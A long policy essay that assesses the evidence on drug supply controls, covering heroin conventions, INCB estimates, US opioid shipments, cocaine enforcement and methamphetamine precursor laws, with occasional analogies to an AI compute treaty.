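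Reported heroin production fell from nearly 4,000 kilograms in 1930 to about 600 in 1935. Those figures come from governments and leave out illegal output, but seizures in Egypt, which had a severe heroin problem, provide a rough check. Egyptian authorities recorded 10,000 seizures containing heroin in 1929 and 261 in 1934. Hashish seizures also fell by 60 percent, so changes in policing may explain part of the drop. They can hardly explain all of it, because opium seizures rose over the same years.

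### Illicit laboratories take over

Traffickers who could no longer buy from licensed factories began to make heroin themselves. According to Renborg, police found 54 secret factories between 1929 and 1936, 33 of them in 1934 and 1935. Most were small laboratories with simple equipment, often in or near countries that grew opium. *European Drug Traffic and Traffickers Between the Wars* (Block, 1989) recounts that by the end of the 1930s professional criminals owned such factories around the world.

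They could do this because heroin is easy to make from morphine, and the two conventions put no limit on how much opium farmers grew. The estimates system also could not stop a government that wanted to break it, for example by running illegal factories itself. A plant in Seoul under Japanese rule made 1,244 kilograms of heroin in 1938, more than the world's medical needs.

The conventions largely ended diversion from the factories. The heroin trade continued, though the conventions probably reduced it for a while, since a few dozen small laboratories would have struggled to replace tons of factory-made drugs.

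### The estimates system today

The Single Convention took over the 1931 scheme, and INCB now runs it. Suppose a country expects its hospitals to use 100 kilograms of morphine next year and wants to add 20 kilograms to its reserves. Its health ministry sends these figures to INCB, which can question them before confirming them. Once confirmed, they limit what the country may obtain. Under Article 21, the amount of each drug that it makes and imports in a year may not exceed

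medical and scientific use + conversion into other drugs + exports + additions to stock + special purposes.

If the country makes 50 kilograms itself, it can import 70. A hospital supplier that wants to buy some of this abroad asks its own government for an import authorisation. Before issuing an export authorisation, the seller's government must verify that the document is genuine and that the shipment fits within the buyer country's total. Both governments report the shipment in their quarterly returns, and after the year ends they report how much their countries made, used, traded and held in stock. INCB compares the returns. If the exporting country reports 70 kilograms and the importing country 60, INCB asks both governments to explain the difference.

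Many returns are late or missing. By November 2024, INCB had received estimates for 2025 from 167 countries and territories, or 78 percent of those it asked, and 33 countries were operating that year on estimates the Board had made for them. Fifty-three governments had sent no annual statistics for 2023. Most of the large producers and consumers did report, but the Board worried about the quality of some of their data. At the March 2026 session of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the American delegate complained that more than half of states had missed the deadline for estimates and a quarter had sent none, according to CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026).

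The Board follows up when figures disagree. It asked 32 countries about mismatches in their 2023 narcotics trade, and 21 had replied by November 2024. They mostly blamed clerical errors or said they had listed a transit country as the buyer. The Board also contacted 18 countries that seemed to have imported or exported too much, but only six answered.

This system covers a large lawful trade. In 2023, factories made 178.8 tons of morphine, well below the 2012 peak of 475.3 tons, along with 85 tons of oxycodone and 2.6 tons of fentanyl. They also made 944 kilograms of heroin, which doctors in some countries prescribe to people with long-term opioid dependence.

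### What "very low" diversion covers

In its annual report for 2025, INCB described the diversion of lawfully made drugs as "very low". It said diversion of psychotropic substances, which include sedatives and stimulants and are covered by a separate 1971 treaty, had "virtually stopped". The UN Information Service calls both "unheralded international success stories", but its summary gives no diversion rate for either.

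The evidence for this claim is strongest for trade between countries. Traffickers diverted large amounts of psychotropic drugs from international trade in the 1970s and 1980s, when the 1971 treaty did not require permits for many of them. The United Nations then asked governments to require permits for all of them, and every major trading country now does. INCB knows of only one such diversion in recent years. Others could have escaped notice, since INCB found 685 discrepancies in the psychotropic trade data for 2023, and only just over half the governments it had asked about the previous year's discrepancies had replied. But it would be hard today to lose six tons of heroin and morphine in six months, as happened in 1930.

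The returns give much less information about what happens inside a country. A pill dispensed on a valid prescription counts as medical use, whether the patient takes it, sells it or never needed it. The Board's phrase also leaves out everything that illicit laboratories make, including nearly all the fentanyl that now kills people in North America. Lawfully made drugs can therefore do a great deal of harm even when diversion is low, as they did in the United States.

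### A hundred billion lawful pills

American makers and distributors must report their sales of the most dangerous prescription drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The reports go into a database, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS), which can trace pain pills from the factory to an individual pharmacy. The public first saw the data in July 2019, after two newspaper companies spent a year in court to get it. CNN (2019) reported that companies had shipped 76 billion prescription pain pills from 2006 through 2012, or roughly 36 a year for every person in the country.

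The Washington Post (2019) analysed the records, counting only oxycodone and hydrocodone, which made up three-quarters of opioid pill shipments to pharmacies. Annual shipments of the two drugs grew by about half, from 8.4 billion pills to 12.6 billion. Six companies distributed 75 percent of the pills and three companies made 88 percent, according to the analysis as printed in the Sun Journal. Two more years of data brought the total number of pills shipped to over 100 billion.

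These are counts of lawful shipments, and many of the pills went to people in severe pain. No one knows how many were diverted or prescribed without good reason. But production needed government approval throughout, because the DEA sets an annual quota for each drug. It raised the oxycodone quota by 400 percent between 2002 and 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department slams DEA for allowing dramatic oxycodone production increase* (2019). The DEA did not start to cut production until 2017.

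Enforcement came late and was mild at first. The Portland Press Herald reports that the DEA began bringing civil and administrative cases against distributors in 2006 and pursued more than a dozen companies over the next decade. Prosecutors did not file the first criminal charges against wholesalers until 2019. McKesson, the largest distributor, paid $13 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. In 2017, when its annual revenue was nearly $200 billion, it paid $150 million to settle similar claims.

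The large sums came from lawsuits by states, cities and counties. McKesson and two other distributors agreed in 2021 to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years, and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson up to $5 billion. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed to pay about $14 billion more in 2022. Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family, reached a $7.4 billion settlement in 2025, after the Supreme Court rejected an earlier deal. Penalties this large might well have changed how companies behaved in 2006, but they came after most of the pills had been sold.

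### Why the records did not lead to action

The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) examined the DEA's work from 2010 to 2017. It concluded that the agency had been slow to respond and had failed to use either its data systems or its strongest administrative powers to detect and stop diversion.

Part of the problem was that each sale looked legal. A licensed company sold to a licensed pharmacy, which filled prescriptions from licensed doctors. ARCOS recorded quantities and addresses but not whether a patient needed the drug, much as a register of AI chips would not show what a data centre was computing. A small-town pharmacy that ordered millions of pills stood out, but someone had to look for it and then prove the orders were improper.

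The warnings that should have prompted such a search were incomplete. Distributors must report suspicious orders separately, but the DEA's database of these reports held entries "from very few registrants", according to the inspector general, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). In 2007, the agency had also stopped using a database of medical examiners' reports that could have helped it connect shipments with deaths. Distributors could see their own sales to a pharmacy but not their competitors', so for years only the DEA could add up the total.

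The quota was a weak backstop because it was based partly on past sales and expected medical demand, so it rose when doctors prescribed too much. Quartz reports that makers later defended themselves by arguing that they had simply followed the DEA's quotas and regulations. INCB's estimates have the same weakness, because governments calculate their needs largely from what their doctors already prescribe.

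The companies also had political influence that no cocaine trafficker could openly use. The DEA's strongest tool was an order that immediately suspended a company's registration. In 2016, after industry lobbying, Congress passed a law that made these orders harder to obtain. Their use had already declined before the law passed. The DEA attributed part of that decline to falling prescriptions and to doctors and pharmacists who gave up their registrations voluntarily, according to Fox Business' *DEA response to opioid crisis questioned in new Inspector General report*.

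When authorities and companies did restrict the supply of prescription opioids, many users turned to illegal drugs. In 2010 Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths then rose fastest in states where people had misused OxyContin most. Fewer people would probably have switched if the controls had come earlier, before so many were dependent.

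### Methaqualone

The sedative methaqualone, sold in the United States as Quaalude, is often cited as proof that controlling a few legal makers can destroy an illegal market. By 1980 it was one of the most popular illegal drugs in the country. Traffickers bought the powder in bulk from legal factories in Europe and Asia and shipped it to Colombia, where others pressed it into counterfeit tablets for the American market. Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, realised that only a few factories made the powder. In the early 1980s he and American diplomats persuaded governments, including those of West Germany, Hungary and China, to restrict production or exports. The last American maker stopped selling Quaaludes around the same time, and Congress banned the drug in 1984.

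Methaqualone use fell sharply. In Monitoring the Future, a national survey of American students, 7.6 percent of high school seniors in 1981 said they had taken the drug in the past year. That share fell to 3.8 percent by 1984 and 1.3 percent by 1989. Cocaine use among seniors hardly changed between 1981 and 1986, so a general loss of interest in drugs can't easily explain the early decline in methaqualone use.

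Still, the evidence is weaker than the story suggests. Much of the account comes from Haislip and other officials, who had reason to be proud of the result, and there was no comparison group. The number of seniors using barbiturates, another family of sedatives, fell by about half between 1981 and 1989 without such a campaign, so part of methaqualone's decline was probably due to a change in taste. Diplomatic pressure, the end of American production and the new ban also came too close together to separate their effects.

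South Africa is the most important counterexample. Methaqualone, known there as Mandrax, remained one of the country's most widely used illegal drugs for decades after lawful factories stopped making it, because illicit laboratories in India and southern Africa produced it instead. Illicit chemists could therefore have supplied Americans too. The campaign against the factories very likely caused a sudden shortage in the United States, but the shortage may have lasted only because American users had easy substitutes and demand was already fading, so a new supply wasn't worthwhile.

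### Patients without morphine

The controls have also left many patients without pain relief, or at least have done little to get it to them. The UN drugs office told the Commission in March 2026 that about 7 percent of the world's people consume 90 percent of its medical opioids, measured in morphine equivalent. INCB measures supply in standard daily doses per million people per day, and considers less than 200 inadequate and less than 100 very inadequate. The average in 2023 was 42 in Africa, 43 in South Asia, and 130 in Central America and the Caribbean. People with advanced cancer or serious injuries in these regions often get no strong painkiller at all.

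INCB answers that the world has enough raw material and that stocks are growing. It suggests that some governments underestimate what their patients need. A low estimate can become self-fulfilling, because it sets a legal limit on imports and few doctors learn to prescribe a drug that hospitals don't stock. But governments can raise their estimates during the year, and INCB trains officials to calculate them better and allows simpler procedures in emergencies. It also names commercial interests, poor medical training and national regulations as causes of shortages.

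That answer is right about the supply of opium but understates the effect of fear of the law. India grows nearly all the world's legal opium. In 1985 it passed a narcotics law with a minimum sentence of ten years for many offences and complicated state licensing for morphine. Pharmacies and hospitals stopped stocking morphine, and medical use fell by about 97 percent, to 18 kilograms in 1997, in a country of nearly a billion people. The Single Convention did not require rules this strict, but it set no penalty for governments that kept drugs from their patients.

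Morphine itself is cheap. A commission from the medical journal *The Lancet* estimated in 2017 that closing the worldwide gap in pain relief would cost about $145 million a year if every country paid the lowest prices some rich countries pay. India simplified its licensing in 2014, but doctors also need training, and pharmacists who have avoided the drug throughout their careers need reassurance.

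## Cocaine: decades of police work against a rising supply

Doctors still use a little cocaine as an anaesthetic, mainly in nose and throat surgery, but hardly any street cocaine comes from medical supplies. Farmers in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia grow coca bushes, and illegal laboratories extract the drug from the leaves. Governments can't stop these laboratories by cancelling a licence, so they have destroyed crops, seized cargoes and arrested people. The United States has done this on a huge scale since the early 1980s. Cocaine is much cheaper there now than it was then, and world production is at a record high.

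### From the farm to the street

The price of a kilogram of cocaine rises more than two-hundredfold between the coca farm and an American street. The leaf price comes from Tom Wainwright's book *Narconomics* (2016), and the prices at later stages come from Caulkins and Reuter. These prices are from different years, so the comparison is rough.

| Stage | Price for one kilogram of cocaine | Share of a $100,000 street price |
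|---|---|---|
| Dried coca leaf, sold by farmers | about $385 | 0.4% |
| Cocaine leaving Colombia | under $1,500 | under 1.5% |
| Cocaine landed in Miami | about $15,000 | 15% |
| Cocaine sold in Chicago, in amounts under a gram | over $100,000 | 100% |

Dealers inside the United States therefore add about 85 percent of the final price. Most of that is payment for risk, since compensation for prison and violence alone made up more than half of the retail price in 1990. Their working time accounts for much less. In Washington, DC, in 1988, the typical daily seller worked 66 hours a month, sold $3,600 of drugs, and could have earned about $7 an hour in a lawful job. At that wage, the seller's time was worth $462, or 13 percent of sales. The share may be higher elsewhere. According to a Chicago gang's accounts from the mid-1990s, street sellers earned about $470 a month on sales of $1,000.

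Destroying crops adds little to the street price because coca leaf is cheap. If eradication doubled the price of leaf, a kilogram of cocaine would cost $385 more to make. The street price would rise by 0.4 percent if each dealer simply passed on the extra cost. Seizures near the source have a similarly small effect. If police caught half of all cocaine as it left Colombia, replacing each lost kilogram would cost traffickers less than $1,500, plus the crew and the boat. Even doubling the price at the American border would raise the retail price by only 10 or 20 percent, according to a 1988 projection that Caulkins and Reuter cite.

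These estimates would be higher if dealers' costs rise with the value of the drugs they handle, as some price data suggest. But the history of farm prices fits the low estimates. Coca leaf prices in Peru have swung wildly with little or no visible effect on buyers of crack, the smokable form of cocaine, in Los Angeles. Opium prices in Afghanistan have also swung wildly with little or no visible effect on distant buyers.

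### Spraying and seizing in Colombia

Under Plan Colombia, which the Colombian and American governments began in 2000, aircraft sprayed coca fields with herbicide while soldiers and police went after laboratories and shipments. By the United Nations' estimates at the time, the area planted with coca roughly halved between 2000 and 2006, but cocaine output fell by only about a tenth because farmers had learned to get more from each hectare.

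Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo (2016), in *The Economics of the War on Illegal Drug Production and Trafficking*, modelled the cocaine trade as a series of stages and fitted the model to data from Plan Colombia. They calculated that reducing the supply by one more kilogram would cost the United States about $940,000 through eradication and $175,000 through interdiction, which means stopping drugs in transit. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the price of a kilogram in Miami. The exact amounts depend on assumptions about how farmers and traffickers respond, but the gap is large enough that interdiction was probably the better use of money.

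A later spraying study by Mejía, Restrepo and Sandra Rozo (2017) depends less on a model. Ecuador had complained that herbicide was drifting across the border, so Colombia stopped spraying within ten kilometres of it. The researchers compared land on either side of the ten-kilometre line. They found that spraying one more hectare reduced coca by only 0.02 to 0.03 hectares, so Colombia had to spray more than 30 hectares to get rid of one.

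Coca spread quickly after Colombia stopped aerial spraying in 2015, as people who favour spraying point out. But the government had also announced, during peace talks with the FARC guerrillas, that it would pay farmers to give up coca, which gave other farmers a reason to plant it. Felbab-Brown (2014), in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, argues that eradication also often pushes local people closer to insurgents and intensifies conflict without bankrupting the armed groups.

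### American prisons and the price of a gram

Most American drug enforcement targets dealers inside the United States, where most of the price is added. *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders* (Kuziemko and Levitt, 2004) reports that state and federal prisons held about 24,000 people for drug crimes in 1980 and nearly 400,000 in 2000, counting all drugs, not just cocaine. About 85 percent of the time drug offenders served was for distribution rather than possession.

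Researchers have to adjust cocaine prices for purity, because dealers often respond to a shortage by diluting the drug instead of charging more. If a gram of powder costs $100 and is half cocaine, the price is $200 per pure gram. In a 2004 study for the White House drug office, RAND estimated that a pure gram, bought in small amounts, cost more than $500 in 1981 and just over $100 in 2003, in inflation-adjusted dollars. Retail purity rose from around 40 percent to around 70 percent. Most of the fall in price came in the 1980s. Prices changed little in the 1990s and then dropped by about another quarter between 2000 and 2007.

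In the early 1980s the market may have grown faster than the number of prisoners, so the risk to each seller could have fallen. That can't explain the later years, because the estimated number of chronic cocaine users fell by a third between 1988 and 2000 while the prison population kept growing. The estimates rest on weak data, but the market would have had to expand enormously to keep pace with imprisonment, and there is no sign that it did. Prices weren't rising, so they did not cause the fall in users. Many heavy users from the boom years grew older and quit or died, and fewer new users replaced them.

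Smugglers may have become more efficient, and the spread of crack may have let dealers work on a larger scale. Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, in *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, propose a less obvious explanation. Dealers who are good at violence make the business more dangerous, and so more expensive, for their competitors. If police lock up the violent dealers, the others may be able to sell for less. This could happen in some markets, but it is hard to test because nobody records how violent each dealer is.

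Prices did rise sharply between January 2007 and September 2009. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported that the price of a pure gram went up by about three-quarters, while purity fell from 67 percent to below 50. Colombia had shifted its efforts from spraying to interdiction, Mexico had sent its army against the cartels, and more cocaine was going to Europe. It is hard to say how much each contributed, but the episode suggests that a big enough disruption near the source can affect American users, which one would not expect from the simple sums about replacement costs.

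### Measuring the effect of tougher enforcement

Cocaine prices might have fallen further without imprisonment, so their fall does not prove that imprisonment had no effect. Kuziemko and Levitt tried to isolate that effect by comparing states. Their price data came from purchases by undercover agents, more than 2,000 in a typical year. They checked whether cocaine became more expensive, relative to the national trend, in states where drug enforcement grew faster than elsewhere. They measured enforcement both by drug arrests per resident and by the share of arrests that led to prison.

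An extra 280 drug arrests a year per 100,000 residents was associated with a 12 to 22 percent rise in cocaine prices. The share of arrests leading to prison had no statistically significant effect on prices, with estimates ranging from a slight fall to a 9 percent rise. Together, the changes in enforcement between 1985 and 1996 raised cocaine prices by an estimated 5 to 15 percent. If a one percent price rise cuts consumption by one percent, people used 5 to 15 percent less cocaine. Kuziemko and Levitt thought this benefit, along with a small drop in other crime, was unlikely to justify the cost of so many more prisoners.

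The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If demand for cocaine grows in a state, the price may rise and police may make more arrests, which would make arrests seem to raise the price even if they don't. If police step up arrests where cocaine is getting cheaper, the estimate will understate the effect of arrests. The purchases are also not a random sample of sales, and the records contain so many errors that the results made no sense until Kuziemko and Levitt removed the most extreme prices.

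Even so, this is one of the more favourable results in a small literature. In their review, Pollack and Reuter found little evidence of higher prices, even at the level of the trade that police targeted. A price rise of 5 or 10 percent would be easy to miss in data this poor, but a doubling would probably have shown up.

### A record supply

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates world cocaine production from satellite images of coca fields and surveys of farmers' harvests. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, part of its World Drug Report 2026, estimates that 4,100 tons were produced in 2024, with a range of 3,800 to 4,700. The estimate for 2023 was 3,708 tons, according to ReliefWeb, and the estimate for 2014 was less than a quarter of the 2024 figure. The 2014 figure is also uncertain, and Drug War Facts' *Estimated Worldwide Cocaine Seizures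 According to UNODC* gives two estimates for that year, 746 and 943 tons, which differ only in how much cocaine analysts assumed laboratories could get from the same leaf.

Farmers grew coca on 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times the area in 2014. Production more than quadrupled over the same period, so each hectare must have yielded roughly 50 percent more. In 2024 the area grew by only 2 percent but output rose by about a tenth, so a government that counted only fields would have missed most of that increase.

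Seizures grew as well. Colombia seized about 966 tons in 2024, or 40 percent of the world total, as Palacios (2026) reports in *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds*. That implies a world total of about 2,400 tons, compared with 2,275 in 2023. Over the two decades to 2024, the amounts made and seized rose together, with a correlation of 0.95 in UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*. Police may have become better at finding cocaine, but seizures would also have risen if traffickers had simply shipped more. Either way, seizures did not stop the market from growing. UNODC's *Global cocaine market* suggests that the amount left for consumers could have quadrupled between 2015 and 2024.

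### Why seizures cannot be divided by production

The 2,400 tons seized can't be compared directly with the 4,100 tons produced, because the production estimate assumes 100 percent purity, while police weigh whatever they find, including moisture and anything traffickers have mixed in. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 59 percent, which therefore overstates the share of cocaine that police seize. In 2011 the White House's *Cocaine seizures outstripping production not exactly* reported that cocaine seized on the high seas averaged 75 percent purity, even before American dealers had diluted it. About 85 percent of the cocaine seized leaving South America contained levamisole, a veterinary deworming drug.

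Average wholesale purity also varied by region in 2024, from 76 percent in the Americas outside North America to 72 percent in North America and 67 percent in Europe, according to UNODC's *Cocaine purities*. If the 2,400 tons of seized cocaine had been 70 percent pure, they would have contained 1,680 tons of pure cocaine, or 41 percent of production. At 60 percent purity the share would be 35 percent, and at 80 percent it would be 47 percent. The range in the production estimate makes the share even less certain.

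Nobody can make this correction properly, because the purity of most seizures is unknown. Some countries also count coca paste and cocaine base, which are earlier stages of production. Several agencies or countries often work together on a large seizure at sea, and more than one may report it, as a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts warns. Counting makes a large difference in Colombia, where UNODC's figure of 966 tons for 2024 is more than three times the 279.7 tons counted by InSight Crime, a news organisation that covers organised crime, according to Colombia One's *Cocaine Seizures Increase in Colombia, and Venezuela is the Main Route*. Police may also seize cocaine in a different year from the one in which it was made. UNODC's estimate of the share that police intercepted in 2014 ranged from 43 to 68 percent.

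Price and purity are better signs of whether seizures are making cocaine scarce, since dealers who run short charge more or dilute it further. Instead, average retail purity in the countries that report to UNODC rose from 43.5 percent in 2010 to 59.4 percent in 2024. EUDA's *Cocaine* (2026), a report from the European Union's drugs agency, found that the retail price in Europe had fallen over the past decade while purity had risen by 44 percent.

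European ports show that seizures alone can be a misleading measure of the cocaine supply. EU countries seized 419 tons in 2023 and 330 in 2024, with falls of 64 percent in Belgium and 36 percent in the Netherlands. But cocaine residues in wastewater, which indicate use, rose in 48 of 85 cities between 2024 and 2025 and fell in only 16. Customs officers had tightened controls at big ports such as Antwerp and Rotterdam, and traffickers had turned to smaller ports, transfers between boats at sea, and chemical methods of hiding cocaine in plastics and other materials. The number of seizures rose even as their total weight fell. *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026), by the organised crime research group GI-TOC, also concludes that the market did not shrink significantly.

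Police now make a larger share of their seizures near the source, where cocaine is cheapest to replace. South America accounted for 64 percent of world seizures in 2024, up from 40 percent in 1998.

### Violence in Mexico

Traffickers can't take a dispute over territory or a stolen shipment to court, so they often settle it by force. When demand is inelastic, a shortage raises the total value of the trade and gives them more to fight over. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo, 2020) tested this with monthly records of cocaine seizures in Colombia and killings in Mexico. In months when Colombian police seized more cocaine, violence in Mexico rose, especially near the American border and where several cartels competed. The paper estimates that the falling supply from Colombia could account for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in violence in Mexico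 between 2006 and 2009.

Colombian police are unlikely to time their seizures in response to events in Mexican towns, which makes it more plausible that the seizures caused the killings. By this estimate, most of the increase still had other causes. One was probably the Mexican government's campaign against the cartels. President Felipe Calderón, of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), sent in the army in December 2006, and mayors from his party tended to support the crackdown.

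In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015), Melissa Dell compared towns where a PAN candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. Luck partly decides close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. After a narrow PAN victory, the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month was about 8 percentage points higher, a large effect given that such killings occurred in only about 6 percent of the monthly records in the sample. Most of the dead were involved in the drug trade. Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the gang in control and that rivals then tried to take over its territory.

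Dell also mapped the cheapest routes to the American border and predicted where traffickers would go when a PAN victory made one of them harder to use. The value of confiscated drugs rose by nearly a fifth in towns on the predicted new routes, and violence increased there too. Some of the trafficking that seemed to have been stopped in one town had therefore moved to another.

This evidence is stronger than that from most studies of drug enforcement, because luck helped decide which towns got a PAN mayor. But it covers only a few years, in a country where several armed cartels already fought over routes. Violence might eventually fall if a government kept up the pressure for much longer, but comparing close elections can't show whether it would.

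### Having a ban and enforcing it harder

Supporters of prohibition can accept nearly all of this evidence and still defend the ban, because cocaine would be much cheaper if it were legal. Some analysts estimate that the black-market price is two to four times what a legal price would be, and others say ten times or more. The lower estimates allow for the taxes and regulations that a legal seller would face and a smuggler avoids. Even a doubling is a far larger price increase than the 5 to 15 percent that Kuziemko and Levitt attribute to a decade of tougher enforcement.

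A ban can have this effect without intensive policing because it keeps ordinary businesses out. No supermarket will stock cocaine, no bank will knowingly finance a factory for it, and no company can advertise it, even if the risk of prison is fairly small. The people who still sell it have already accepted that risk, and others are ready to replace them, so additional arrests have much less effect. By the same reasoning, a compute treaty could keep most large companies out of forbidden training with fairly modest policing, but the few buyers willing to break the law would be much harder to stop.

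Prohibition probably also reduces cocaine use. About 25 million people used cocaine in 2023, while more than a billion use tobacco. Cocaine might never have become as popular as cigarettes, so the law may not explain the whole gap. But a legal industry would have an incentive to find new customers, and lower prices would help it attract them. Even people who could afford cocaine at its present price may avoid it because they would have to find a dealer, trust an unlabelled powder and risk arrest.

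The case for ever tougher enforcement is much weaker, and enforcement imposes heavy burdens. Caulkins and Reuter put American spending on drug control in the late 2000s at about $40 billion a year, three-quarters of it for enforcement. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 5.9 million people worldwide came into formal contact with the criminal justice system for drug offences in 2024, about two-thirds of them for use or possession. Arresting users might reduce demand, but the studies of dealers provide little evidence on whether it does.

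Caulkins and Reuter think that the level of enforcement in the United States around 1980 would achieve most of the benefits of prohibition. They would have police focus on the most harmful dealers, such as those who use violence or employ children. The main uncertainty is how far a government could cut enforcement before the ban stopped working. If dealers could open shops and advertise without fear of arrest, cocaine would be effectively legal, and its price would presumably fall towards the legal level. The American data can't show how weak enforcement would have to be for this to happen, because they come almost entirely from years when enforcement was already strict.

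## Methamphetamine and fentanyl: controlling the ingredients

Cocaine traffickers buy coca from many thousands of farmers, so police can't cut off their raw material by closing a few businesses. Synthetic drugs need no farmland, but their makers need precursor chemicals, and a few large factories may supply most of an important one. Police might achieve more by controlling those factories than by chasing dealers. A compute treaty would depend on the same strategy working, since only a few companies can make AI chips.

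Methamphetamine, a stimulant whose effects resemble cocaine's but last much longer, is the best test of this idea. In the 1990s most American producers made it from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, the active ingredients in common cold remedies. Anyone with some skill could turn these chemicals into the drug, but making the chemicals required a large and complex industrial plant. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, a Correctional News summary of an investigation by the Portland *Oregonian*.

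### Two suppliers in 1995

In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two American suppliers that appeared to provide more than half of the precursors used in the country's methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects in *The War on Drugs*. They took prices and purity from DEA records of drugs its agents had bought or seized. Most of their other data came from California, where methamphetamine use was heavy, and included hospital and treatment admissions, urine tests of people under arrest, and crime reports.

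The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent and treatment admissions by 35 percent. Among people under arrest, methamphetamine use fell by 55 percent. These changes were large and sudden and interrupted years of growth, so it is hard to think of a cause other than the shortage.

The price returned to its earlier level within four months, but purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and drug arrests took about 18 months to approach their earlier levels. Dealers were still selling a heavily diluted drug after the price had recovered, so price alone was a poor measure of how long the shortage lasted.

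Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. One possible reason is that some users stopped stealing because they had stopped using, while others stole more to pay the higher price. Another possible reason is that methamphetamine caused less crime than police believed.

Dobkin and Nicosia thought this might be the DEA's greatest success against the supply of any major drug, but were disappointed that it did so little lasting good. They attributed the success to the small number of precursor suppliers and doubted that police could repeat it with cocaine or heroin. Even methamphetamine producers found other sources within a year and a half.

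### Cold medicine and the move to Mexico

Each time Congress tightened the rules on methamphetamine precursors, producers switched to a form that was still unregulated, according to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg's *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013). A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets. In 1996 Congress regulated sales of more than 24 grams but exempted blister packs, and in 2000 it lowered the limit to 9 grams and kept the exemption. Many producers ended up buying ordinary cold medicine from shops.

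Others went to Canada. The DEA complained at the time that a trafficker there could lawfully fill a lorry with pseudoephedrine. In 2000 Canada imported 55 tonnes of it for all purposes. In one phase of an operation, DEA agents seized 16 tonnes on its way into the United States. Canada began to regulate the chemical in 2003.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of cold medicine. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and many made shops record each buyer's name. The DEA told Congress in 2005 that police had found 51 percent fewer methamphetamine laboratories in Oklahoma in the first year of restrictions and about 42 percent fewer in Oregon in the first four months.

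The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had restrictions with states that did not yet. They estimated that the laws cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36 percent. The laws affected small laboratories most, so domestic production fell by less, about 25 percent. But the price of methamphetamine, adjusted for purity, did not rise, and the researchers found no change in use, which they measured by workplace drug tests and tests of hospital patients. Imports from Mexico were growing at about the same time and probably replaced the lost production.

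This method can't detect an effect that reached every state at once. If Oklahoma's law made methamphetamine scarcer in Texas too, comparing the two states would understate the law's effect. But the national trend gives little reason to think the researchers missed a large effect. Nonnemaker, Engelen and Shive (2011), in *Are methamphetamine precursor control laws effective tools to fight the methamphetamine epidemic?*, also found some effect on domestic production, while prices fell and purity rose.

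The laws still benefited people who lived near the laboratories, which produce toxic waste and sometimes explode. But millions of people with colds had to queue at a counter and show identification.

Mexico later banned most uses of pseudoephedrine, and large producers there switched to a process that starts from different chemicals. The drug is now cheaper and purer than it was before any of these laws. Samples that the DEA tested in 2022 averaged 96.6 percent purity, according to a document from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) that attributes the fall in cost partly to industrial-scale production. (The seizures averaged about 27 kilograms, so these samples describe the wholesale trade better than the street.)

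The Czech Republic had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its methamphetamine came mostly from people cooking small amounts, often from cold medicine, until the government restricted sales of the medicine. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime and foreign nationals then became more involved, with no clear improvement in arrests or poisonings. The restrictions changed who supplied the market, as Prohibition did in American brewing. Criminal groups with foreign contacts can import chemicals in bulk instead of relying on local pharmacies as home cooks do.

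### The iron law of prohibition

A ban may also change the product. In 1986 Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal cannabis, wrote in *National Review* that the harder police enforce a drug ban, the more potent the drugs become. He called this the iron law of prohibition and used it to explain the spread of crack.

Smuggling a kilogram costs roughly the same whatever drug it contains, so a drug with more doses per kilogram is cheaper to smuggle per dose. Suppose it costs $10,000 to get a kilogram across a border. That adds $10 to each dose of a weak drug with 1,000 doses per kilogram, but only 20 cents to each dose of a strong one with 50,000. If tougher enforcement doubles the cost of smuggling, it adds another $10 to each weak dose and only another 20 cents to each strong one, which increases the strong drug's advantage.

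American alcohol prohibition offers some support. Beer is bulky and hard to hide, and the economist Clark Warburton estimated in 1932 that beer consumption per person had fallen by about 70 percent since the years before the First World War, while consumption of spirits had risen by about 10 percent. But he also found that people were drinking much more wine, which is bulky too. Households could make wine from legally bought grapes, so they didn't need to smuggle it.

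Fentanyl is now the most cited example. It is roughly 50 times as potent as heroin, and since about 2013 it has replaced heroin in most of the United States. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list several reasons why potent synthetic drugs are harder to police than drugs from plants, including that they are cheap to make, that they are hard to detect, and that producers can choose among many precursors.

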